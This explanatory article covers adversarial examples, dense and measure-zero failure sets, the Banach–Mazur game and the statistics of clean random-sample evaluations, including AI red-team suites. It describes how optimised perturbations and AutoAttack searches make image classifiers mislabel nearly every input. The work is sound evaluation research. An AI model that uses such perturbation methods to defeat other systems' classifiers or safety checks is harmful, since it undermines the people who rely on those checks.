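# Dense but measure-zero failure sets: why random-sampling evaluations of AI systems can miss failures that lie near every input

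## Failures near every input that no test set contains

A dense but measure-zero failure set is a hypothetical set of inputs on which an AI model fails. "Dense" roughly means that there are failures arbitrarily close to every possible input, and "measure zero" roughly means that a randomly drawn input has probability zero of being a failure. A model with such a failure set would pass randomly drawn tests of any length, but someone who knew where to look could make it fail by changing any input very slightly.

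The idea comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper on networks that label images. The networks did well on ordinary test pictures, but the researchers could make them mislabel every picture they tried with a change that people could hardly see. To explain how both could be true, they suggested that the failures might be distributed like the rational numbers (the fractions). The question still matters because running a system on a sample of inputs and counting the errors remains a standard way to evaluate AI.

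### A classifier and its mistakes

A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is enough to introduce the vocabulary. CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 60,000 colour photographs, with 6,000 for each of ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function, f, that takes those numbers and returns one of the ten labels. Developers fit it to 50,000 of the photographs and keep the other 10,000 for testing.

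RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs. For comparison, it includes one classifier trained without protection against such changes. This classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 (a common image network design), labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly.

The *input space* is the set of all inputs a model could receive, together with a defined distance between any two of them. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, this classifier's input space is a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Every possible photograph of that size is a point in the cube, but nearly all the points are patterns of coloured static.

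Papers on this subject switch between several measures of distance. One is the largest change to any single colour value. Another is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root. Szegedy and colleagues reported a third, which they called distortion:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and n the number of values in each. Distortion is the Euclidean distance between the pictures divided by √n, which gives the size of a typical change per value. If all 3,072 values move by 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale computers use to store colours, the largest change and the distortion are both 0.031. The Euclidean distance is 1.74 because many small changes add up.

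The *failure set* is the set of inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as wrong under a stated criterion. For a classifier, the natural criterion is whether the model's label f(x) for an input x matches the true label c(x), so the failure set is F = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up and assumes that every input has exactly one true label, such as the label a person would give it. This is an idealisation for inputs like coloured static, which nobody would call a cat or a truck.

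The *input distribution* describes how likely different inputs are to occur in a test or in use. For CIFAR-10, it favours inputs that look like photographs of the ten classes rather than covering the cube evenly. The *failure rate*, μ(F), is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution μ falls in the failure set F. The same failure set can have a high failure rate under one distribution and a negligible one under another.

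Nobody can compute μ(F) directly, because nobody can list F. In a *random-sampling evaluation*, the tester estimates μ(F) by drawing inputs independently from a fixed distribution and counting the failures. For example, an accuracy of 94.78% on 10,000 photographs means 522 mistakes and an estimated failure rate of 5.22%. If the tester observes no failures, the evaluation has a *clean result*. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most work in machine learning has traditionally assumed that training and test examples are all independent draws from one distribution. CIFAR-10 comes close to this. Its test set contains exactly 1,000 pictures of each class, which independent draws would almost never produce, but the difference is harmless here.

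Testers usually care less about those particular 10,000 pictures than about the population they were drawn from. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for language models. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Both measures are averages over ordinary inputs, so neither covers inputs that someone has altered on purpose.

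### Small changes that someone chooses

An *adversarial example* is an input that a model gets wrong, made by a small, deliberately chosen change to an input it gets right. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to people but gets a wrong label. A *random perturbation* is a change in a randomly chosen direction. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", later came to prefer a wider definition that includes any input designed to cause a mistake, even one very unlike an ordinary input. The puzzle about why failures lie so close to correctly handled inputs arises from the original, narrower definition.

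The change has to be small for a practical reason. Asking people to label every altered picture would be slow and expensive, so researchers need another source for the true label, and Goodfellow describes how they copy it from the nearest picture that has one. A small change keeps a cat a cat. (Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to make the change imperceptible.)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three criteria in use for deciding that an altered input x′ is a failure. They require the model's label f(x′) to differ from its label for the original input f(x), the true label of the altered input c(x′), or the true label of the original c(x), respectively. Only the comparison with c(x′) directly tests whether x′ belongs to F. But all three criteria agree if the model labeled x correctly and the change was too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly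 always hold for accurate classifiers and small changes.

RobustBench also scores classifiers on altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track allows changes of up to 8/255 to any colour value and uses AutoAttack, a combination of four search methods, to find changes that cause errors. This lowers the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0%. Random sampling found the classifier's 522 ordinary mistakes. The classifier labelled the other 9,478 photographs correctly, but practically every one of them has a neighbour within 8/255 that it mislabels and that the test set does not contain.

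Developers can harden a classifier by training it on adversarial examples, which helps a good deal but doesn't remove the problem. The top entry on RobustBench scores 93.68% on ordinary pictures and 73.71% on altered ones. Across 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel reports averages of 87.49% on ordinary pictures and 53.44% on altered ones, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on ordinary pictures. The gap is just as visible on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four hardened ImageNet classifiers that score between 71.0% and 79.7% on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, and between 42.2% and 62.3% when AutoAttack may change each value by up to 4/255. Goodfellow points out that scores on altered pictures are usually upper limits, because a better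 search might find failures the existing one missed.

### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption they thought was implicit in much of the field, that a network's answers should be stable very close to a training picture because a tiny change does not normally alter what the picture shows. To find exceptions, they took a picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length for which the network f gives f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

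Solving that problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so they approximated it. They minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network favours the label l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. A standard optimisation routine did the minimising, and the authors varied c in search of a small change that produced the label l. The approximation errs in a known direction. The nearest picture with the label l may be closer than the one the search turns up, but it cannot be farther away.

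They ran the search on several small classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, on the photograph classifier AlexNet, and on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters on top of which they had trained a car detector. They reported that for every sample they found a close, visually hard to distinguish picture that the network got wrong. The average distortion over 64 AlexNet pictures was 0.0065, or less than two steps per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose their examples strictly at random, with no filtering afterwards. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration "ostrich".

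On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the small neural networks tested to 0%. A simple linear classifier also fell to 0%, at a distortion of 0.062. The most resistant model took a distortion of 0.14, but it was a linear classifier constrained so strongly in training that it misread one in five test digits even without distortion.

The 0% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes that caused wrong labels and reported how much distortion it took to mislabel every image. The finding is how small those changes were. By comparison, when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, the digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. That noise is about sixteen times larger than the chosen changes.

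Another of their experiments allows a comparison at equal size. They split the MNIST training images in half, trained three networks, and measured the share of test digits that each network got wrong.

| Network (units per layer) | Unaltered digits | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.06 | Changes chosen for that network (average distortion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | 100% (0.062) |
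| 123-456-10, first half of the data | 2.1% | 2.6% | 100% (0.059) |
| 100-100-10, second half of the data | 2.1% | 2.4% | 100% (0.058) |

Noise of about the same size raised the error by at most half a percentage point, so the damage must depend heavily on the direction of the change, not just its size.

Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, so the failures are not all specific to one network. Digits altered to fool the first network in the table gave the second an error rate of 26.2% and the third, which was trained on none of the same pictures, 5.9%. Enlarging the same changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%.

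Finding a failure near every picture tested is strong evidence that failures lie near other pictures of that kind. It doesn't prove that they lie near every point of the input space, most of which is static that the researchers had no reason to search.

Goodfellow notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier in 2013. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to dating the field from 2014, since a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments was held as early as 2007. But the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was the one that caught the attention of deep-learning researchers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award (ICLR, 2024).

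### The comparison with the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues thought their results seemed nearly contradictory, because a network that did well on pictures it had never seen also misclassified pictures indistinguishable from them. At the end of the paper, they suggested that this might be because the set of failures is "of extremely low probability", so a test set never or rarely contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so there is one near virtually every test picture.

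Fractions of whole numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number on the number line. For example, the square root of one half, 0.70710678..., is not a fraction, but 7/10, 707/1000 and 70,710/100,000 get closer and closer to it. Yet a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. If fractions are the inputs on which a model fails, and all other numbers are inputs it handles correctly, then random draws have probability zero of hitting a failure, even though a deliberate search can find one arbitrarily close to any input.

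This was a guess, and the authors presented it as one. In the paper's next sentence, they say that they do not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs appear and leave the matter to future research. None of their experiments measured the probability of the failures their search had found. Two of them returned to the comparison a year later, with a new co-author, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

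The suggestion runs together three questions that are better kept apart:

1. Is the failure set close to every input? The 2013 searches bear on this, for pictures from a few collections. "Close" could mean within some small distance, or within any distance however small, and only the fractions are known to be close in the stricter sense.
2. Is the failure set too thin for random sampling to hit? The answer may depend on the sampling. A test set samples the input distribution, whereas Gaussian noise samples the surroundings of a single picture.
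3. Does the comparison with the rational numbers explain how closeness and rarity can go together? A model's failures might be both close and rare without being arranged as the fractions are.

Later sections answer these questions, starting from exact definitions of "dense" and "measure zero".

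## Dense, meagre and measure-zero sets

The comparison with the rational numbers relies on density and measure, which are two notions of size. A third notion, meagreness, is easy to confuse with both. *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) compares meagreness with measure and shows that a set can be as small as possible by one standard and as large as possible by the other.

The simplest examples are sets of numbers between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as inputs to a model that takes a single number. The same definitions apply in the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 images, with small balls in place of short intervals.

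### Dense and nowhere dense

A set is *dense* if every interval, however short, contains one of its members. The rational numbers are dense, because any interval longer than 1/q contains a fraction with denominator q. The irrational numbers, such as the square root of one half, are dense too, so a set and its complement can both be dense.

A set is *nowhere dense* if it is not dense in any interval, which means that every interval contains a smaller interval with no points of the set. Oxtoby calls such a set "full of holes". Being nowhere dense is a stronger property than not being dense. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1/2 is not dense, because it has no points between 0.6 and 0.7, but it is not nowhere dense, because it is dense in the interval from 0 to 1/2.

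The best-known nowhere dense set is the Cantor set. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove the open middle third, which leaves two pieces. Remove the middle third of each piece, then of each of the four pieces that remain, and so on forever. The Cantor set consists of the points that are never removed. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 1/3ⁿ, so no interval longer than 1/3ⁿ fits inside the set. This holds for every n, so the set contains no interval.

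### Measure zero

On the line, measure is ordinary length, extended to sets more complicated than intervals. A set has *measure zero* if, for every positive number e, one can cover it with a sequence of intervals whose lengths add up to less than e. The Cantor set has measure zero because the pieces left after n rounds cover it, and their total length is (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 0.0003 after 20 rounds and shrinks toward zero. Yet it has as many points as the whole interval, in the sense that one can pair them off exactly.

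The link with sampling is direct. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of landing in an interval equals its length. A set that fits inside intervals of total length 0.001 then has a probability of at most 0.001. If it also fits inside intervals of total length 0.000001, and so on without limit, its probability can only be zero. (Probability zero does not mean impossible. Every draw returns some number, and each number had probability zero beforehand.)

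Changing the input distribution can change a set's measure but not whether the set is dense, because density depends only on distances. Suppose a sampler tosses a coin until it lands heads, then returns 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. It always returns a rational number, so the rationals have probability one under its distribution, although they are exactly as dense as before.

### Meagre and comeagre

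A set is *meagre* if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. "Countable" means that the sets can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. A set is *comeagre* if its complement is meagre. René Baire introduced the idea in 1899 and called meagre sets "sets of first category", which is why mathematicians call this way of judging size "category".

The Cantor set is meagre because it is already nowhere dense. The rationals are meagre for a different reason. One can list them by denominator:

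0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, ...

A set containing a single real number is nowhere dense. The rationals are a countable union of such sets, so they are meagre, and their complement, the irrationals, is comeagre.

So the rationals are both dense and meagre, which shows that a meagre set can be dense. A nowhere dense set cannot be dense, but a meagre set need not be nowhere dense. A finite union of nowhere dense sets still misses some subinterval of every interval, but a countably infinite union can meet every interval.

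Meagre sets still cannot fill an interval, by Baire's theorem. Given any interval and a meagre set made up of nowhere dense sets N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, we can choose a smaller closed interval (one that includes its endpoints) inside the first that misses N₁, then another inside that one that misses N₂, and continue. Closed intervals nested in this way have at least one point in common, and that point lies in none of the N's. Every interval therefore contains a point outside the meagre set, so every comeagre set is dense.

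### A dense set with almost no length

The rationals are dense and have measure zero, but they are a set of isolated hits, in that no fraction has a whole neighbourhood of fractions around it. A slightly larger set is dense, contains a whole interval around each of its members, and still takes up as little room as one likes:

1. Choose a small positive number e, such as 0.01.
2. Go through the list of rationals above, and around the k-th one put an open interval (one without its endpoints) of length e/2ᵏ. Ignore any part that sticks out below 0 or above 1.
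3. Let U(e) be the set of all numbers covered by at least one of these intervals.

The intervals have lengths e/2, e/4, e/8 and so on, which add up to e. Some intervals overlap, so the length of U(e) is at most e. The set is dense because it contains every rational. It is also *open*, which means that each of its members has a small interval around it that lies wholly inside the set.

Intervals around all the fractions can still leave numbers uncovered. The French mathematician Émile Borel proved that intervals covering a stretch of the line must have a total length at least as great as that stretch. With e = 0.01, at least 99% of the numbers between 0 and 1 lie outside U(e). The square root of one half, 0.70710678..., is one of them. A fraction with denominator q always differs from it by at least 1/(4q²), while the intervals shrink at least as fast as 1/2^q, and with e = 0.01 none of them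 is long enough to reach it.

If U(0.01) were a model's failure set, every input would have failures arbitrarily close to it, but a uniformly random input would have at most a 1% chance of being a failure.

### A comeagre set of measure zero

B is the set of numbers that belong to all of U(1), U(1/2), U(1/3) and so on, and A is its complement. Oxtoby uses essentially this construction to split the real line into a meagre set and a set of measure zero.

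B has measure zero because, for every m, it lies inside U(1/m), which has length at most 1/m. Each U(1/m) is also open and dense, so every interval contains a smaller interval inside U(1/m), and the numbers outside U(1/m) form a nowhere dense set. A, the complement of B, is the union of these sets over all m, so A is meagre and B is comeagre. A random draw still lands in A with probability one.

B contains every rational and must contain much more. If it contained only the rationals, it would be meagre, and the whole interval would be the union of two meagre sets, A and B, which contradicts Baire's theorem.

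Sets like B also arise naturally. Oxtoby shows that the Liouville numbers, which mathematicians had long studied, are comeagre and have measure zero. A Liouville number is an irrational number that fractions approximate extremely well. For every n, some fraction p/q with q greater than 1 lies within 1/qⁿ of it. One example is 0.110001000..., with a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. Cutting the number off just before a long run of zeros gives a very accurate fraction.

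A set can also be meagre without having measure zero. A *fat Cantor set* is a nowhere dense set with positive length. We can make one by removing a gap of length 1/4 from the middle of the unit interval, then a gap of 1/16 from each of the two remaining pieces, then 1/64 from each of the four, and so on. The gaps add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2, so the remaining set has length 1/2. It contains no interval, because the pieces become arbitrarily short. Smaller gaps give fat Cantor sets with lengths 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. cp4space's *Meagre sets and null sets* points out that the union of all these sets is meagre and has length 1.

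Oxtoby generalizes this from length to any probability distribution on an ordinary space such as the cube, provided that no single input has positive probability. The argument works much as it does on the line, because one can list a dense sequence of inputs and put a ball around the k-th that is small enough to have probability below e/2ᵏ. Whether a neural network's failures could form such a set is a separate question, because networks are far more regular than arbitrary sets.

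### Six sets compared

The table applies each definition to six subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. The last column assumes a uniform random draw.

| Set | Dense | Nowhere dense | Meagre | Comeagre | Measure zero | Chance that a random draw hits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Irrationals | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Cantor set | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
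| Fat Cantor set of length 1/2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1/2 |
| B, the comeagre null set | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| A, the complement of B | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

The chance that a random draw hits a set depends only on the set's measure. The four dense sets in the table have chances of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so we can't infer how often a random test will find a failure from the fact that failures are dense. Density does mean that every input has failures arbitrarily close to it.

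Knowing that a failure set is meagre doesn't tell us how likely a random input is to fall in it, or whether the set is dense. The four meagre sets have probabilities of 0, 0, 1/2 and 1, and two of them are dense. Comeagre sets are always dense, but only their density matters to someone looking for a nearby failure. The 2013 suggestion mentions only low probability and density, so it doesn't use category.

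### The Banach–Mazur game

Perhaps category could still be useful in another way, for instance to describe what a determined searcher can reach. Around 1928, the Polish mathematician Stanisław Mazur invented a game that makes this idea precise, and his colleague Stefan Banach worked out who wins.

Two players take turns choosing closed intervals forever, each inside the one before. Either player can ensure that the intervals shrink to a single point. One player, the seeker, wants this point to be a failure, and the other, the avoider, wants it not to be. Banach proved that the player who moves second can guarantee a win exactly when the opponent's target set is meagre. One direction of the proof repeats Baire's argument. If the opponent's set is the union of nowhere dense sets N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, the second player chooses an interval that misses Nₙ on the n-th move.

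Suppose first that the failures are the rationals. They are meagre, so the avoider can win. The strategy is easiest to see in an equivalent version of the game that Oxtoby describes, in which the players take turns writing blocks of decimal digits of any length. On the n-th turn the avoider writes n zeros followed by a 1. Whatever the seeker writes, the resulting decimal never settles into a repeating pattern, so the number is irrational. The seeker loses even though every interval the players choose contains rationals. Unlike the seeker, an ordinary attacker who knows that the model fails on 7/10 can submit 7/10.

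Let the failures be the set B. The seeker can win by choosing an interval inside U(1/m) on the m-th move, which is always possible because U(1/m) is open and dense. The seeker can thus find a failure even though a random draw has probability zero of hitting B.

To win this way, the seeker must choose intervals very precisely. Suppose the avoider's first move is the interval from 0.707 to 0.708. The simplest fraction in it is 29/41, which is number 520 on the list, so the interval around it in U(1) has length 1/2⁵²⁰, and the seeker has no wider target there. The seeker must therefore fix more than 150 decimal places in a single move, and later moves require still more. A tester could not play this way, because no camera measures brightness to 150 decimal places and the game takes infinitely many turns. If the players stopped after any finite number of moves, the remaining interval would contain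 both failures and non-failures, so neither player would have won.

Brihaye and Menet (2013), in *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems*, show more exactly how precision separates category from probability. In one of their examples the players write strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the second player wins if one can cut the infinite string into blocks that each consist of a word followed by its mirror image. Winning is easy, since the second player just writes the opponent's latest block backwards. The set of winning strings is therefore comeagre. But its probability P is zero if the digits are random. The chance that n random digits are followed by their mirror image is 1/3ⁿ, and the rest of the string must then be a winning string as well, so

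P ≤ (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ...) · P = P/2,

which is possible only if P = 0.

The second player's moves in this example have no maximum length, because the opponent can write a block of any length and the reply has to match it. Brihaye and Menet explain that if the second player instead has a winning strategy whose moves all stay below some fixed length, random digits produce a winning string with probability one. This is because a short block has at least some fixed chance of turning up by luck, and an infinite string offers infinitely many opportunities. They also define a game in which the second player must offer a set of continuations with a combined probability of at least α, for some fixed α above zero, and the opponent picks one of them. If the second player has a winning strategy in that game, random digits again produce a winning string with probability one.

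This helps explain why category has a practical use in software verification. *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems* (Varacca and Völzer, 2006) calls a system "fairly correct" if the runs that satisfy its specification form a comeagre set. For example, if someone tosses a coin forever, the specification "heads comes up at some point" fails only in the run that is all tails. A strict checker would reject the system because of that run, but a checker for fair correctness would accept it. The paper shows that, for systems with finitely many states and specifications that a finite automaton can check, the satisfying runs form a comeagre set exactly when they have probability one, under mild conditions on the probabilities. This is because the second player in the Banach–Mazur game then needs only a strategy that depends on the current state, and with finitely many states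 such a strategy has a longest move.

The match between possibility and probability is weaker in systems whose states vary continuously, as the inputs to an image classifier do in the mathematical idealisation. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies what one can conclude about a randomly disturbed system from knowing only which disturbances are possible. It defines fairness using small balls rather than comeagre sets. Given a fixed countable collection of balls, a run is fair if it visits infinitely often every ball that lies wholly within reach infinitely often. The paper proves that almost every run is fair, so anything true of all fair runs is true with probability one. But something can be true with probability one without being true of all fair runs, because two kinds of disturbance can have the same range but different averages,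 and a steady drift in one direction can decide where the system ends up.

Category is also a poor basis for testing because it has no counterpart to the law of large numbers. Random-sampling evaluations work because, with probability one, the share of failures among independent draws converges to the failure rate as the number of draws grows. Suppose instead that two players take turns extending an endless string of passes and failures. One player can always add enough passes to bring the share of failures below 1%, and then enough failures to push it above 99%. The strings whose share of failures never converges therefore form a comeagre set. Oxtoby notes a similar breakdown in dynamical systems, where limiting frequencies exist for almost every starting point in the sense of measure, but possibly only for a meagre set of starting points.

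### Lebesgue's density theorem

Measure also constrains what a set can look like close up. Take a set E and a point x, and consider the share of a small interval around x that belongs to E:

share(h) = length of E between x − h and x + h, divided by 2h

*Lebesgue's density theorem* states that, as h shrinks to zero, this share tends to 0 at almost every point outside E and to 1 at almost every point inside E. "Almost every" means the exceptions form a set of measure zero. The theorem requires E to be *measurable*, meaning that it has a well-defined length, as every set in the table does. It also holds in the cube, with balls in place of intervals and volume in place of length.

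For a square in the plane, the exceptions are the points on its boundary. The share tends to 1 at points inside the square and to 0 at points outside it. It tends to 1/2 along an edge and to 1/4 at a corner, but the edges and corners have no area. Oxtoby describes the theorem as giving sets an "all or none structure" at small scales. It follows from the theorem that no measurable set can take up exactly half of every interval.

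("Density" has a different meaning here from "dense". The share can tend to zero even at a point that has members of the set arbitrarily close to it.)

For example, the set U(0.01) meets every interval, so it has members arbitrarily close to the square root of one half. But all the fractions between 0.707 and 0.708 come at number 520 or later on the list, and the intervals around them are so short that U(0.01) takes up less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ of the interval from 0.707 to 0.708. For a set of measure zero, such as the rationals or B, the share is exactly zero in every interval.

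Applied to a failure set, the theorem means that around almost every correctly handled input, a small enough random perturbation will almost never cause a failure. It does not determine how small the perturbation must be. For example, a model with inputs from 0 to 1 could be alternately right and wrong on stripes one millionth wide. Near every input, about half of all perturbations of up to 8/255 would cause a failure. For an input in a correct stripe, the share would fall to zero only for perturbations too small to leave the stripe.

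## What a clean random sample rules out

Suppose a tester draws inputs from the same distribution the model will face in use. Even then, a clean result has limits, and changed distributions and deliberate attackers bring further problems.

### The chance of missing every failure

Let p be the failure rate. A single draw misses the failure set with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that N draws all miss it is

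(1 − p)ᴺ

For small p, this probability is close to e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A test with one expected failure comes out clean 37% of the time, and a test with three comes out clean 5% of the time.

A failure set of measure zero has p = 0, so a random sample of any size N misses it with probability 1. The same holds for an infinite sequence of tests, because countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. We would therefore expect clean tests if the comparison with the rational numbers held literally, but we would also expect them from any sufficiently small positive failure rate. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 tests come out clean 99% of the time, and the tester cannot then distinguish this model from one whose failures have measure zero.

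The formula contains only p and N, so the position of the failures doesn't matter. For example, U(0.01), the dense set made of tiny intervals around all the fractions, has some length L. The interval from 1 − L to 1 has the same length but no member within 0.79 of the input 0.2, yet N random draws have the same chance of missing each set.

Real classifiers can also fail rarely on random inputs yet have failures close to almost every input. On ordinary photographs, the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench makes slightly fewer mistakes than the top hardened one (5.22% against 6.32%), so it does better on a random test even though AutoAttack fools it almost every time.

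Software testers have long distinguished how often a program fails from where its failures lie. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe a faulty program by its failure rate and its failure pattern, which may be a scatter of points, a strip or a block. Because strips and blocks are more common in practice, adaptive random testing draws several candidate inputs and runs the one farthest from all the inputs that have already passed. These draws depend on one another, so the probability of a clean sample is no longer (1 − p)ᴺ and depends on where the failures lie as well as on their rate.

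### The rule of three

After a clean result, the tester knows N and wants to know how large p could be. A common standard is to reject any rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. The upper limit is therefore about

p = 3/N

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. The usual error bar doesn't help in such cases because it depends on the observed failure rate, so its width is zero when there are no failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026)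 credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero events do not show zero risk.

The "95% confidence" describes the procedure of reporting 3/N as an upper bound after every clean result. The bound is wrong only if the true failure rate is higher and the test still comes out clean, which happens at most 5% of the time.

With 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion queries a day could fail at that rate, producing 300,000 failures daily. The table shows how often a set of tests of a given size comes out clean, and how many tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

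| Failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 2,995,731 |

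The figure of 300,000 failures a day is an upper limit, and forecasting the actual number requires a prior belief about p. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after N clean tests is 1/(N + 2), which gives about 100,000 failures a day. Jeffreys's prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives about 50,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such priors can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that using a cautious 95% limit in a later decision may backfire. It recommends stating what one actually believes about the rate and using that instead.

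*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a clean result well. Its system uses language models to turn written requirements into a formal engineering notation, and all 604 test cases ended without an error. The paper reports this as a failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and only for cases drawn from the same mixture of four models.

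### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from belief instead of confidence limits. (A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour.) Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at some rate p, or at a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

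Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ᴺ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. The result is strong evidence for the lower rate when Λ is near 0, and no evidence either way when Λ is 1.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 would pass all of them 59.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.0005 would do so 77.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005 instead, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

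It is hard to distinguish a model from one with half its harm rate, because the two behave so similarly. The 520 clean results are somewhat stronger evidence when the comparison is with a model that never fails. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 is 0.59 times as likely to produce them as a model that never fails.

Kaur's term for the most that a single result could shift the odds, given a limit on the number of tests, is the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation. For clean results, one can turn the formula round and ask which harm rates a given budget can deal with. If the odds must fall at least to a fraction τ of what they were, the harm rate must exceed roughly

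p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, r = 1/2 and τ = 1/2, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher of the two rates is below it, 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than the lower one.

Halving the odds is a low bar, and Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, then τ must be 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000, so a budget of 100,000 trials is barely enough for the second case.

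Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm. For 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and at 1 in 100 it provides 1.4 times as much evidence. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so seeing only one already favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more. For much rarer harms, a single observed harm is far more informative than a clean result.

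### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At 1 in 1,000, 2,995 prompts are needed, more than any of the suites contains. A model with that harm rate would pass all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite 73.1% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, a suite would need more than 140 times as many prompts as the largest of the eight, which has 2,100.

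Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1 in 100 and another has half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with the smallest suite to 59.3% with the largest. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The audit concerns only sample size. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the calculations used only the number of prompts in each suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions.

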